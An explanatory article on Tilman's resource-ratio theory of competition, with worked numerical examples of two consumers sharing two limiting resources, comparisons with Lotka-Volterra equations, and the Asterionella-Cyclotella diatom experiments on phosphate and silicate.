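# Resource-ratio theory and the coexistence of two competitors on two limiting resources

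## The two-resource diagram and how to read it

Ecologists use resource-ratio theory to predict whether two populations that draw on the same resources will both persist or one will displace the other. It is part of community ecology, the study of how species that live in one place affect one another. The standard case has two consumers, such as two species of algae in a lake, and two resources, such as phosphate and silicate. Each consumer lowers the level of both resources for the other. Roughly, both can persist when each takes proportionately more of the resource that limits its own growth more, and the surroundings supply the two resources in a ratio that suits them both. This result comes from a graph with the level of one resource on each axis, and understanding the theory mostly means learning what the lines on that graph represent.

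LibreTexts' *Resource competition*, a chapter in an online textbook, traces the idea of competition through resources to the mathematician Vito Volterra in the late 1920s. But the competition equations that ecologists inherited from Volterra and Alfred Lotka left out the resources. They included a number for how much each species slows the other's growth but didn't explain why it does. In *Resources*, the ecologist David Tilman (1980) objected that such equations describe competition better than they predict it. His example was G. F. Gause, who in 1932 tried to estimate these numbers for two competing yeasts and had to rely on intuition about the effect of inhibitory substances, because the equations gave no guidance.

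Robert MacArthur, who had built some of the first models with explicit resources, warned in 1972 that a model based on mechanism would have to fit each species separately and would lose generality. Jesús Alberto León and Daniel Tumpson nevertheless gave a criterion in 1975 for coexistence on two kinds of resource. Tilman generalised their criterion and expressed it as a diagram, borrowing from microeconomics, which uses similar curves to show how people trade off two goods. To use his method, one needs to know how fast the resources arrive, how fast the consumers die, how much they consume, and how their growth responds to resource levels. Tilman's 1982 book, mostly about plants, develops all its theoretical arguments graphically.

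### Growth, losses and supply

Tilman defines a resource as something that a population uses up and whose greater availability, over some range, raises the population's growth. Warm water may speed the growth of algae, but temperature is not a resource because the algae do not use it up. Bare ground can be a resource. Prairie plants that colonise disturbed patches need open space as well as soil moisture, and each plant that settles leaves less space.

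Two equations carry the whole theory:

dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ [ fᵢ(R₁, R₂) − mᵢ ]

dRⱼ/dt = gⱼ(Rⱼ) − Σᵢ Nᵢ fᵢ(R₁, R₂) hᵢⱼ

Here Nᵢ is the population size of consumer i, and Rⱼ is the level of resource j. Each population changes by growth minus losses. The function fᵢ gives growth per head at the current resource levels, and mᵢ gives losses per head, from death or, in a flow-through vessel, from washout. Each resource changes by supply minus consumption. The supply is gⱼ, and hᵢⱼ is the amount of resource j that goes into making one new member of consumer i. Total consumption of resource j is hᵢⱼ times the number of new members of consumer i, summed over the consumers.

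Tilman models the supply of each resource as gⱼ = a(Sⱼ − Rⱼ), where Sⱼ is the level at which the resource would settle without consumers and a is its renewal rate. This equation describes a chemostat, a laboratory vessel into which fresh medium flows at a steady rate while the same volume flows out. In *Competition for resources*, van Opheusden, Hemerik and colleagues (2015) point out that it also suits a lake with streams running in and out. They note the slightly odd consequence that the net inflow of a resource is greatest when almost none is left. A low level in the water therefore doesn't imply a small supply, because a large population can keep a resource scarce even while a lot of it flows in.

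Living resources, by contrast, regrow from what consumers leave, as grass does under grazing. For such cases, *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (Cui, Marsland and Mehta, 2024) describes MacArthur's model, in which each resource grows by itself towards a maximum level.

### From R* to the isocline

It helps to begin with a single resource. Growth climbs as the resource becomes more plentiful and then levels off, because no organism can feed and divide beyond a certain pace. Somewhere on the way up, growth just equals losses. That level is R* ("R-star"), the consumer's minimum requirement. Below it the population shrinks and above it the population grows. A common choice for the growth curve is f = F·R/(R + k), where F is the fastest possible growth rate and k is the resource level that gives half of it. Setting f equal to m yields

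R* = k·m / (F − m)

provided that F exceeds m; otherwise no amount of the resource will save the population. With k = 1, m = 1 and F = 2.5, a case that van Opheusden and colleagues compute, R* is about 0.67. The formula also makes clear that R* belongs to a consumer in a particular setting. Flush the vessel faster, so that m goes up, and the same organism needs a higher resource level to hold its ground.

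When two consumers compete for a single resource, the one with the lower R* wins. Suppose consumer A has an R* of 0.5 and consumer B an R* of 1. B on its own draws the resource down to 1 and holds it there. A can still grow at that level, so once A arrives, the resource falls towards 0.5, which is below the level B needs, and B dies out. This is called competitive exclusion. With two resources, the winner may be harder to predict, because A may have the lower R* for one resource and B for the other.

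The diagram plots the level of resource 1 on the horizontal axis and the level of resource 2 on the vertical axis, so each point is a possible state of the environment. A population's zero net growth isocline (isocline for short) is the line through all the points where its growth equals its losses. It is the two-resource counterpart of R*. The population declines on the side of the line nearer the origin and grows on the far side.

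The shape of the isocline depends on how the two resources combine. Take essential resources first. A consumer needs all of its essential resources, and plenty of one cannot replace another, as phosphorus cannot do the work of nitrogen in a plant. In the simplest version, each resource by itself would allow a certain growth rate, and the population grows at the smaller of the two:

f(R₁, R₂) = min [ f₁(R₁), f₂(R₂) ]

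The limiting resource is whichever gives the smaller figure, and its shortage sets the current growth rate. Suppose a consumer has an R* of 1 for resource 1 and 3 for resource 2. It breaks even at the point (1, 3). Moving right, to (5, 3) or (50, 3), leaves growth at the break-even rate because resource 2 limits it. Moving up, to (1, 30), also leaves growth at that rate, because resource 1 limits it. The isocline is therefore an L with its corner at (1, 3), one arm running right and the other running up. It never meets an axis, because the consumer needs both resources to survive.

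Two resources are substitutable if either can sustain growth without the other, as two sugars can for a bacterium. de Boer (2019), in *Tilman diagrams*, uses the simplest case, in which the contributions add up and growth is c₁R₁ + c₂R₂. Setting growth equal to the loss rate m gives a straight line that meets the axes at R₁ = m/c₁ and R₂ = m/c₂. For a consumer with the same two minimum levels as before, the line runs from (1, 0) to (0, 3). The population therefore holds steady at (0.5, 1.5), which is half of each minimum, whereas it would die out there if the resources were essential. So R* for an essential resource is the level the consumer needs however much there is of the other, while R* for a substitutable resource is the level it needs when the other is absent.

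A single formula, close to one in Cui and colleagues, connects the two shapes:

f(R₁, R₂) = [ (c₁R₁)ⁿ + (c₂R₂)ⁿ ]^(1/n)

Setting n = 1 gives the plain sum and the straight line. As n falls towards minus infinity, the expression approaches the minimum of the two terms, known as Liebig's law of the minimum, and the isocline approaches the L. At n = −2 the consumer still needs both resources, but the corner is round. The population now shrinks at (1, 3), and with the resources in that same ratio it breaks even only at about (1.41, 4.24). Tilman calls such resources interactive. His evidence for plant nutrients favoured the sharp corner. M. R. Droop had grown a marine alga with limited supplies of vitamin B12 and phosphate, and G-Yull Rhee had grown a freshwater alga with limited supplies of phosphate and nitrate. The minimum rule held up in both cases.

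Tilman distinguishes several further types. Complementary resources have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects, so the isocline bows towards the origin. For example, people who eat certain beans with rice get up to 40% more usable protein than if they eat the two separately. Antagonistic resources have a smaller effect together, and the isocline bows outwards. In the extreme case, which Tilman calls switching, the consumer lives entirely on whichever resource allows faster growth. A pair is hemi-essential if one resource suffices alone while the other can only reduce how much of the first is needed, as sugary fruit does in a diet of seeds. These labels describe pairs, so nitrate and ammonium may substitute for each other while phosphate is essential relative to either. Terms also vary between authors. León and Tumpson called essential resources "perfectly complementary",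 and *Competition for Two Perfectly Substitutable Resources*, a 1989 thesis from McMaster University, still uses that name.

### Supply point and consumption vector

The isocline shows the resource levels at which a consumer's population neither grows nor shrinks. Finding the point on the isocline where resource levels will settle requires two more elements in the diagram.

The supply point marks the levels that the two resources would settle at if nothing consumed them. Tilman's diagrams represent richer and poorer habitats by supply points in different places. A consumer can grow from small numbers if the supply point lies beyond its isocline, but dies out even without a competitor if the point lies on the origin side. Tilman assumes that both resources renew at the same rate a. Supply therefore pushes any resource levels straight towards the supply point, and more strongly the further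 away they are.

Consumption works against supply. The consumption vector is an arrow showing the proportion in which a consumer uses the two resources, and its slope is the amount of resource 2 consumed per unit of resource 1. For essential resources, Tilman draws the arrow in the proportion required for growth, reasoning that surplus intake of one resource brings no extra growth. For perfectly substitutable resources, he assumes that a forager eats what it encounters, in proportion to abundance, so the arrow points at the origin.

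R* is easy to confuse with the consumption vector. R* is the level of a resource in the environment, whereas the consumption vector describes how much of each resource goes into new organisms. A species may need large amounts of a resource and still have a low R* for it if its uptake is very efficient.

The resting point for essential resources is where a line drawn from the supply point, parallel to the consumption vector, meets the isocline. *A graphical theory of competition on spatial resource gradients* (2011) describes how a growing population depletes the resources, moving the state of the environment along this line until it reaches the isocline. There, growth equals losses and consumption equals supply, so the population and the resources stop changing.

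### One consumer in numbers

In this example, the consumer with the L-shaped isocline needs at least 1 unit of resource 1 and 3 units of resource 2. It uses 1 unit of resource 1 and 2 units of resource 2 for each unit of new population, and its loss rate is 1 per unit of time. The supply point is (10, 10) and the renewal rate is 1. Growth curves with a maximum rate of 2 and half-saturation levels of 1 and 3 give the two minimum requirements.

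A few individuals arrive while the resources stand at (10, 10). Resource 1 would allow growth at 2 × 10/11, about 1.82, and resource 2 at 2 × 10/13, about 1.54. The smaller rate applies, and it exceeds the losses of 1, so the population grows. It removes two units of resource 2 for each unit of resource 1, so the levels fall along a line through (9, 8) and (8, 6). When resource 2 reaches 3, growth is 2 × 3/6 = 1, which equals the losses, and the levels stop falling. Resource 2 has fallen by 7 and resource 1 by half as much, so the levels settle at (6.5, 3).

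The supply of resources sets the population size. At equilibrium, resource 2 flows in at 1 × (10 − 3) = 7 units per unit of time. Each unit of population uses 2 of these to replace its losses, so the inflow supports a population of 7/2 = 3.5. The calculation for resource 1 gives the same result, since it flows in at 10 − 6.5 = 3.5 and each unit of population uses 1. Resource 2 is limiting, while resource 1 is far above the level of 1 that the consumer needs. The population cannot grow large enough to make resource 1 limiting. That would take a population of 9, which would use 18 units of resource 2 per unit of time, and even a vessel empty of resource 2 takes in only 10.

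Moving the supply point shows how the diagram works as a whole.

| Supply point | Resting levels | Population | Limiting resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | (6.5, 3) | 3.5 | resource 2 |
| (20, 10) | (16.5, 3) | 3.5 | resource 2 |
| (10, 12) | (5.5, 3) | 4.5 | resource 2 |
| (10, 21) | (1, 3) | 9 | both |
| (10, 30) | (1, 12) | 9 | resource 1 |
| (10, 2) | (10, 2) | 0 | too little of resource 2 |

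Ten more units of resource 1 don't change the population and accumulate unused. Two more units of resource 2 add one unit of population, but the level of resource 2 stays at 3 because consumers take up all the extra supply. Measuring only resource 2 would therefore not reveal the increase in its supply. The only change in the water is that resource 1 falls from 6.5 to 5.5, because the larger population uses more of it. The limiting resource changes at the supply point (10, 21), which lies on the line through the corner of the L parallel to the consumption vector. Resource 2 ends up limiting for supply points below that line, and resource 1 for those above it.

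The simple drawing also depends on the two resources renewing at the same rate. If both renewed twice as fast, the levels would still settle at (6.5, 3), but the population would be 7 instead of 3.5. If only resource 1 renewed twice as fast, the population would stay at 3.5, but the levels would settle at (8.25, 3), off the line that the construction uses. The equations still work when the rates differ.

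Suppose instead that the resources are substitutable and the consumer eats them in proportion to their abundance, with the same supply point and minimum levels. The line from (10, 10) now runs towards the origin and meets the straight isocline at (0.75, 0.75). Each resource ends up below the level the consumer would need to live on it alone.

The population and the resource may not approach the resting point smoothly. Van Opheusden and colleagues simulated one consumer on one resource. When they cut both the renewal rate and the amount of resource per consumer to a tenth, the resting levels stayed the same, but the population and the resource overshot them and then spiralled in.

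### The assumptions

This way of reading the diagram depends on conditions that a stirred flask of algae meets fairly well but many other situations do not. Tilman calls two of them critical. One is that consumers affect each other only through resources, so in the equations the growth rate f depends on R₁ and R₂ and never directly on the number of competitors. This excludes fighting, poisoning, crowding, mutual help and trade. The exclusion of trade is an obvious difficulty for applying the model to humans and AI systems. The same condition also makes the diagram possible. Because a competitor matters only through the resource levels it leaves behind, the same two axes work for any number of consumers.

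The other assumption is that the resources do not affect each other's supply. Phosphate flowing into a lake does not slow the arrival of silicate. But two prey species that compete for the same food reduce each other's supply, and Tilman warns that the equations may then fail unless the model includes that interaction.

Each consumer's requirements are also fixed. Its growth curve, losses and consumption don't change, so its isocline doesn't move. *Evolution of resource specialisation in competitive metacommunities* uses nearly the same equations but lets the consumers' ability to take up each resource evolve under selection, with better uptake of one resource meaning worse uptake of the other.

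A less obvious condition of Tilman's stability analysis is that species only consume resources and do not release or create them. Lerch, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *How public can public goods be?*, consider bacteria that make a resource and leak part of it to their neighbours. They find that the R* rule still holds, so the strain that can keep the resource at the lower level wins. A producing strain that keeps enough of the resource for itself can leave less of it in the surroundings than a non-producing strain would, because production supports more cells, which take the leaked resource back up.

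The model also leaves out chance events and migration, which Cui and colleagues list among the things that consumer-resource models neglect. It predicts where a system ends up but not how soon. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that if one competitor's advantage is slight, the loser can decline so slowly that an experiment ends before anyone sees it lose.

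## Two consumers on two resources, worked in numbers

The consumer in the last example, now called A, has minimum requirements of (1, 3) and uses the two resources in the proportion 1 to 2. A second consumer, B, is A's mirror image. It has minimum requirements of (3, 1) and uses 2 units of resource 1 and 1 unit of resource 2 for each unit of new population. B has the same loss rate and maximum growth rate as A, and the renewal rates and the supply point (10, 10) are unchanged.

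A has the lower R* for resource 1 and B has the lower R* for resource 2. This pattern, called a requirement trade-off, makes coexistence possible but doesn't ensure it.

### Where both consumers settle

If both populations hold steady, the resource levels must lie on both isoclines. The corners of the isoclines are at (1, 3) for A and (3, 1) for B. The horizontal arm of A's isocline meets the vertical arm of B's at (3, 3), and the isoclines have no other point in common. At (3, 3), resource 1 would allow A to grow at a rate of 1.5, but resource 2 allows only 1, which equals A's loss rate, so resource 2 limits A. By the same calculation, resource 1 limits B.

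So each consumer is limited by the resource for which it has the higher requirement. Huisman and Weissing (2001), in *Biological conditions for oscillations and chaos generated by multispecies competition*, show that this must be true at any such equilibrium. If A held steady while limited by resource 1, the level of resource 1 would be 1, and B, which needs 3, would be dying out. It also follows that no more than two consumers can coexist at equilibrium on two resources, because only one consumer can have the highest requirement for a given resource.

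The population sizes follow from balancing supply against consumption. At (3, 3), each resource flows in at 10 − 3 = 7 units per unit of time. Both consumers replace their losses at a rate of 1, so the balance is

resource 1: N_A + 2N_B = 7

resource 2: 2N_A + N_B = 7

The solution is N_A = N_B = 7/3, or about 2.33. Each population is smaller than the 3.5 it would reach alone, but together they total about 4.67. The total is higher because A alone leaves a lot of resource 1 unused, and B can use it.

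### The invasion test

The balance equations show that both populations could stay at 7/3, but not that they would get there. A simple check is the invasion test, in which one consumer settles alone and we then work out whether a few individuals of the other could increase at the resource levels the first leaves behind.

A alone holds the resources at (6.5, 3). There, resource 1 would let B grow at 2 × 6.5/9.5, about 1.37, and resource 2 would let it grow at 2 × 3/4 = 1.5. Even the smaller rate exceeds B's losses, so B increases, at first doubling about every 1.9 units of time. B alone holds the resources at (3, 6.5), where A can increase at the same rate, so neither consumer can keep the other out.

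The diagram gives the same answer without growth rates. In *A graphical theory of competition on spatial resource gradients*, the test for essential resources is whether the corner of the invader's isocline lies below and to the left of the resident's resting point. B's corner is at (3, 1) and the resident's resting point is at (6.5, 3), so B can invade.

We can also calculate where the invasion stops. A's population is steady only when resource 2 is at 3. Each unit of B uses 1 unit of resource 2 per unit of time, so A must shrink by half a unit to free that much. Each unit of B also uses 2 units of resource 1, while the loss of half a unit of A frees only 0.5, so each unit of B lowers resource 1 by 1.5. Resource 1 can fall by 3.5, from 6.5 to 3, before B stops growing. B therefore reaches 3.5/1.5 = 7/3, and A falls from 3.5 to 7/3.

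Van Opheusden and colleagues simulated a case of this kind. The resources first rose to their supply levels because there were few consumers. The system then approached the state with only B before A increased and the two settled into coexistence. The state with only B is a saddle point, which the system can approach from some directions but leaves in others, so it lasts only if A is entirely absent.

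Passing the invasion test in both directions is enough for coexistence in a broad class of models, according to Cui and colleagues, but it is not always necessary. In some systems, a consumer that fails when rare can succeed if it arrives in large numbers.

### What coexistence requires

Stable coexistence requires that the isoclines cross, that the supply point lie in the coexistence region, and that each consumer use proportionately more of the resource that limits it more.

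The isoclines must cross because otherwise no resource levels let both populations hold steady. The coexistence region comes from the balance equations. Let D₁ and D₂ be the distances from the crossing point to the supply point along the two axes, so that both are 7 in the example. For other supply points the solution is

N_A = (2D₂ − D₁)/3

N_B = (2D₁ − D₂)/3

A's population is positive only if D₂/D₁ is greater than 1/2, and B's only if D₂/D₁ is less than 2. The coexistence region is therefore the wedge between two lines from (3, 3) with slopes of 1/2 and 2, which are the slopes of the two consumption vectors. If the supply level of resource 1 is 10, both consumers persist when the supply level of resource 2 is between 6.5 and 17.

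The general condition is an inequality that Tilman derived. Here C_A1 is the rate at which one unit of A uses resource 1, and the other symbols follow the same pattern:

C_A2/C_A1 > D₂/D₁ > C_B2/C_B1

In the example, this inequality is 2 > 1 > 1/2. Geometrically, the arrow from the crossing point to the supply point must lie between the directions of the two consumption vectors. Any mixture of A and B uses the resources in a proportion between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so no mixture could balance an inflow with a proportion outside that range.

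The last requirement is stability. Suppose a disturbance leaves slightly too much A. Each extra unit of A uses 2 units of resource 2, which limits A, and 1 unit of resource 1, which limits B. The surplus therefore slows A's growth twice as much as B's, and the populations move back towards balance. With the growth curves used here, a small difference between the populations halves about every 1.8 units of time.

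More generally, Tilman's stability condition requires that the resource that more limits a consumer's growth make up a larger share of that consumer's consumption than of its competitor's. The consumer need not use more of that resource in absolute terms.

He derived the condition from a standard test of whether small disturbances die out. The last part of the test ran to several pages, and he could complete it only by also assuming that the amounts each individual consumes change only slightly when resource levels change slightly. Consumers that use essential resources in fixed proportions, as A and B do, meet this assumption automatically.

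Tilman's analysis covers small disturbances near the equilibrium. *Exploitative competition of microorganisms for two complementary nutrients in continuous cultures* (Hsu, Cheng and Hubbell, 1981) proves a stronger result for two essential resources in a chemostat that washes out consumers and resources at the same rate. When the conditions hold, the system ends at the two-consumer equilibrium whenever both consumers are present at the start. The example meets the paper's assumptions, since its loss and renewal rates are both 1. A and B would therefore reach 7/3 each even if one began a thousand times more abundant than the other.

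A third consumer could change the result. Suppose C needs 2 units of each resource and uses them equally. C can grow at (3, 3), and alone it would draw both resources down to 2, which is too little for either A or B. At the supply point (10, 10), C displaces both A and B. At (10, 15), however, A and C coexist with a population of 4 each, and only B dies out. *Geometry of ecological coexistence and niche differentiation* (2023) extends the coexistence region to communities of many species. In its example of five species on two resources, the supply point determines which species survive. According to Tilman, more than two species can persist on two resources if the supply varies from patch to patch, because different pairs can then coexist in different patches.

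### When the supply is too lopsided

Suppose A and B stay the same and the supply point moves to (10, 20). Its distances from the crossing point along the two resource axes are 7 and 17, and their ratio of about 2.43 is above the limit of 2. The formula for N_B now gives a negative number, so there is no equilibrium with both consumers.

A alone would bring the resources to (1.5, 3) and reach a population of 8.5. B cannot grow there because it needs 3 units of resource 1. B alone would bring the resources to (3, 16.5) and reach a population of 3.5, but A can grow there. So A displaces B, even though B could persist without A. The extra resource 2 harms B indirectly by supporting more A, which uses up the resource 1 that B needs.

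The change is gradual within the coexistence region.

| Supply point | Population of A | Population of B | Resting levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 5) | 0 | 3.5 | (3, 1.5) |
| (10, 8) | 1 | 3 | (3, 3) |
| (10, 10) | 2.33 | 2.33 | (3, 3) |
| (10, 14) | 5 | 1 | (3, 3) |
| (10, 20) | 8.5 | 0 | (1.5, 3) |

In the three rows where both consumers persist, the levels of both resources are identical, so measuring them would not reveal the change in supply that cut B from 3 to 1. B declines even though it also needs resource 2, because resource 2 did not limit it.

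This can be tested in the field by adding one nutrient, which should favour only the species it limits. Tilman cites an experiment in which Willis (1963) fertilised plants on the sand dunes of Braunton Burrows for two years. Of ten species, four increased when he added nitrogen, one when he added phosphorus and one when he added potassium, and none of the six responded to more than one of these. The pattern agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for the full set of conditions, because it does not show how much of each nutrient the plants used.

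Van Opheusden and colleagues also simulated a supply point outside the wedge. The system first approached the state with only one consumer, then settled into a lasting state with only the other, so an early lead doesn't show which consumer will win.

### When the consumption vectors are swapped

In the next case, the supply point is again (10, 10) and both sets of minimum requirements are unchanged, but the consumers swap consumption rates. A now uses 2 units of resource 1 and 1 unit of resource 2, and B does the reverse. The isoclines still cross at (3, 3), the supply point is inside the wedge, and the balance equations give 7/3 for each population. But each consumer now uses relatively more of the resource that limits the other.

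A small surplus of A now draws mainly on resource 1, which limits B, and slows B's growth twice as much as A's. As B declines, it leaves more of resource 2, which limits A, so A grows further. The difference between the populations doubles about every 1.8 units of time, as fast as it halved before.

Neither consumer can now invade when the other is established. With A alone, the resources settle at (1, 5.5) and A's population at 4.5, but B needs 3 units of resource 1. With B alone, the resources settle at (5.5, 1) and B's population also at 4.5, but A needs 3 units of resource 2. Either way, the newcomer's growth replaces only half its losses. Whichever consumer is established first therefore keeps the other out, which ecologists call a priority effect. Predicting the outcome requires the starting numbers as well as the requirements, the consumption and the supply.

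The two consumers may still appear to coexist for a time. In a simulation by van Opheusden and colleagues, the system moved close to the two-consumer equilibrium before one consumer died out. Which one survived depended on the starting numbers.

Tilman describes how such a case could arise. A consumer might take up more of a resource than it needs for growth, which he calls hoarding or luxury consumption. If that resource limits its competitor, the hoarder can exclude the competitor from habitats where both could otherwise persist. He suggests this may be an important competitive strategy.

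The effect of swapping the vectors also depends on the resources being well mixed. In a lake or the sea, algae receive light from above and many nutrients from below. In *A graphical theory of competition on spatial resource gradients*, trait combinations that give coexistence in a uniform environment can give priority effects when the resources arrive from opposite sides, and the reverse can also happen.

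### When one isocline lies inside the other

The third way to prevent coexistence is to remove the trade-off. If B needs 4 units of resource 2 instead of 1, while A's requirements and both species' consumption stay at their original values, the corner of B's isocline moves to (3, 4). That is above and to the right of A's corner at (1, 3), so the isoclines no longer meet.

With supply at (10, 10), B growing alone would still draw the resources down to (3, 6.5) and reach a population of 3.5 despite the change, because resource 1 limits it there. But A can hold resource 2 at 3, which is now too little for B, while B always leaves enough of both resources for A to grow.

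A therefore wins at every supply point that would let B survive. The original B was excluded at (10, 20) but could coexist with A if the supply moved back to (10, 10). No change in supply or in the consumption vectors could keep the altered B from being excluded. A has the lower requirement for both resources, so it wins by the R* rule applied to two resources.

### The same outcomes in the Lotka–Volterra equations

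For A and B, the Lotka–Volterra competition equations, which leave out the resources, are

dN_A/dt = r_A N_A [1 − (N_A + αN_B)/K_A]

dN_B/dt = r_B N_B [1 − (N_B + βN_A)/K_B]

K is the population that a consumer reaches alone, and r is its growth rate when rare. The competition coefficient α measures how much one unit of B reduces A's growth, compared with one more unit of A, and β measures the effect of A on B in the same way. Both consumers persist if α < K_A/K_B and β < K_B/K_A. If both inequalities are reversed, the winner depends on the starting populations. If only the first is reversed, B wins, and if only the second is reversed, A wins.

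These numbers could come from the resource example. With the original consumption vectors, resource 2 limits A. A unit of B uses 1 unit of that resource and a unit of A uses 2, so α is 1/2. By the same reasoning, β is 1/2. The supply point sets K_A and K_B.

| Example | α and β | K_A/K_B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors, supply (10, 10) | 1/2 | 1 | both persist |
| Original vectors, supply (10, 20) | 1/2 | 2.43 | A wins |
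| Original vectors, supply (20, 10) | 1/2 | 0.41 | B wins |
| Swapped vectors, supply (10, 10) | 2 | 1 | whichever is established first wins |

Ecologists who work with Lotka–Volterra models often distinguish stabilising processes, which make each species limit its own growth more than its competitor's, from equalising processes, which reduce the overall difference in competitive strength. *Linking modern coexistence theory and contemporary niche theory* relates both to supply ratios, requirements and consumption. In the first three rows of the table, the coefficients of 1/2 allow coexistence for any K_A/K_B between 1/2 and 2. Moving the supply point to (10, 20) puts the ratio outside this range. In the last row the consumers are equal in competitive strength, but they cannot coexist because each limits the other's growth more than its own.

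The correspondence is limited because the value of 2 in the last row applies only near the crossing point, where resource 2 limits A. When A is alone with the swapped vectors, resource 1 limits it instead, and a unit of B has only half the effect of another unit of A. Cui and colleagues note that competition coefficients derived from resource models often depend on circumstances in this way.

The Lotka–Volterra equations also do not show why a consumer loses. Hsu and colleagues found that each of the four outcomes can arise from more than one arrangement of requirements, consumption and supply. B loses to A at (10, 20), and the altered B loses everywhere, but the equations would give the same result, "A wins", in both cases. Resource theory can distinguish the two cases using measurements of each species grown alone.

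### From separate resources to a single shared one

Coexistence through a trade-off lies between two extremes, one in which the consumers share no resource and one in which the same resource limits both. Varying how much each consumer uses of the resource that does not limit it shows how competition grows. Suppose A uses x units of resource 1 and 2 units of resource 2, while B uses 2 units of resource 1 and x units of resource 2. The original example has x = 1. At x = 0, A needs and uses only resource 2, and B needs and uses only resource 1.

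| x | Slopes bounding the coexistence region | Supply of resource 2 that allows coexistence, with resource 1 at 10 | Each population at (10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and vertical | above 3 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1/4 and 4 | 4.75 to 31 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1/2 and 2 | 6.5 to 17 | 2.33 |
| 1.5 | 3/4 and 4/3 | 8.25 to 12.33 | 2 |
| 2 | both 1 | exactly 10 | any split of 3.5 |

At x = 0 the consumers don't compete. Each has a population of 3.5, the same as it would have alone, and adding resource 2 increases A's population without affecting B's. They coexist wherever there is enough of both resources, even if the two supplies aren't balanced.

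As x increases, the consumers take more from each other and the coexistence region narrows. At x = 2 they use the resources in the same proportion and the region shrinks to a line. On that line any split of the total population can persist, so the populations don't return to a particular split after a disturbance. Tilman found a similar result for perfectly substitutable resources when both consumers eat what they encounter. Their consumption vectors coincide, and they can coexist only at supply points on an infinitely thin line.

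When both consumers use two resources in the same proportion, the resources behave like one. At x = 2 with supply at (10, 12), the level of resource 2 settles at 2 units above that of resource 1, however much the consumers take. Along that line, A can persist until the levels fall to (1, 3), but B can persist only until they fall to (3, 5). A wins because it draws both resources down further, just as the consumer with the lower R* wins on a single resource.

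Both consumers can also be limited by the same resource when the other is very abundant. With the original consumption vectors and the supply point moved to (100, 10), resource 1 is so plentiful that resource 2 limits both consumers. B needs 1 unit of resource 2 and A needs 3, so B draws it down to 1 and A dies out. A's lower requirement for resource 1 gives it no advantage, because neither consumer is short of resource 1.

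In simulations by van Opheusden and colleagues, the consumer with the lower requirement for a single resource won even when its starting population was small and its competitor's was large. Hsu and colleagues point out that this rule depends on a constant supply of the resource. If the resource arrives in seasonal pulses, or is a prey species that reproduces, two consumers can sometimes coexist on it, with populations that rise and fall in cycles.

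## Two diatoms competing for phosphate and silicate

Tilman tested the two-resource theory in the 1970s on two freshwater diatoms, *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*. Diatoms are single-celled algae that build their cell walls from silica, so they need dissolved silicate as well as the phosphate that every alga needs. Both are essential resources. Diatoms also suit the model because they grow quickly and stay evenly suspended in a stirred vessel.

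In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked how so many species of algae can live in a small volume of water while competing for the same few nutrients, a problem he called the paradox of the plankton. Tilman proposed that some of them coexist because different nutrients limit them. To support this, he had to show experimentally that real algae coexist for this reason, and that measurements made beforehand can predict when they will.

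### Measuring each species alone

Tilman and Kilham (1976), in *Phosphate and Silicate Growth and Uptake Kinetics of the Diatoms Asterionella Formosa*, grew the two species separately, with either phosphate or silicate in short supply. They fitted the Monod growth curve, F·R/(R + k), to data from short experiments in closed flasks. They fitted a second model, in which growth depends on the nutrient stored inside the cell, to data from uptake experiments and from longer cultures with regular changes of medium. At steady state, each model's parameters can be calculated from the other's.

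Asterionella grew better at low phosphate and Cyclotella at low silicate, which is a requirement trade-off. In the figures that Tilman used for his competition experiments, Asterionella reached half its maximum growth rate at about 0.04 micromoles of phosphate per litre, and Cyclotella at about 0.25. For silicate, the concentrations were about 3.9 micromoles per litre for Asterionella and 1.4 for Cyclotella.

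The difference came from how efficiently each species used the nutrients inside its cells. Asterionella was almost ten times as efficient as Cyclotella at using internal phosphate for growth, and Cyclotella was more efficient at using internal silicate. Tilman and Kilham found no significant difference between the species in the half-saturation levels for uptake of either nutrient, which reflect the ability to take up nutrients when they are scarce.

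When the loss rate is half the maximum growth rate, each species' minimum requirement for a nutrient equals its half-saturation level, so this case is easy to draw. With phosphate on the horizontal axis and silicate on the vertical, Asterionella's isocline has its corner at (0.04, 3.9) and Cyclotella's at (0.25, 1.4). The isoclines cross at (0.25, 3.9), where silicate limits Asterionella and phosphate limits Cyclotella. Asterionella therefore corresponds to consumer A in the worked example and Cyclotella to consumer B.

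### From the measurements to a prediction

The diagram also needs the consumption vectors. If a cell uses nutrients in the proportion in which it needs them, the slope of its vector equals the ratio of its two minimum requirements. Ecologists call this the optimum ratio because a species supplied at that ratio runs short of both nutrients at the same time. If each species has about the same maximum growth rate on both nutrients, its optimum ratio equals the ratio of its half-saturation levels. For Asterionella, this is 3.9/0.04, or about 98 units of silicate per unit of phosphate, and for Cyclotella it is 1.4/0.25, or 5.6.

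When the supply has much more than 90 units of silicate per unit of phosphate, both species have silicate to spare and compete for phosphate, so Asterionella should win. When it has fewer than about 6 units of silicate per unit of phosphate, both run short of silicate and Cyclotella should win. In between, a different nutrient limits each species, and each uses proportionately more of the nutrient that limits it, so both should persist.

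Tilman (1977), in *Resource Competition between Planktonic Algae*, reported 76 long-term competition cultures along this gradient. He found the results consistent with the predictions of both growth models. According to the summary in Sommer (1986), *Der Einfluß der Nährstoffkonkurrenz auf die Artenzusammensetzung des Phytoplankton*, the two species coexisted at silicate-to-phosphate ratios from 6:1 to 90:1, and Asterionella's share grew as the ratio rose. Only Asterionella survived above 90:1, and only Cyclotella below 6:1.

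Stating the limits as ratios is a slight simplification, because the coexistence region starts where the isoclines cross, not at the origin. With the crossing point above, (0.25, 3.9), and vectors with slopes of 6 and 90, coexistence at a phosphate supply of 10 micromoles per litre requires a silicate supply of about 62 to 881, or ratios from 6.2 to 88. At a phosphate supply of 1, the ratios range from 8.4 to 71. A ratio that allows coexistence in a rich medium can therefore lead to exclusion in a poor one.

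### Why the test was a demanding one

Tilman's model predicted the outcome of competition from cultures of each species grown alone. Unlike the Lotka–Volterra equations, it had no competition coefficients to estimate by growing the two together. Its predictions depended only on each species' response to phosphate and silicate and on the supply of the two nutrients.

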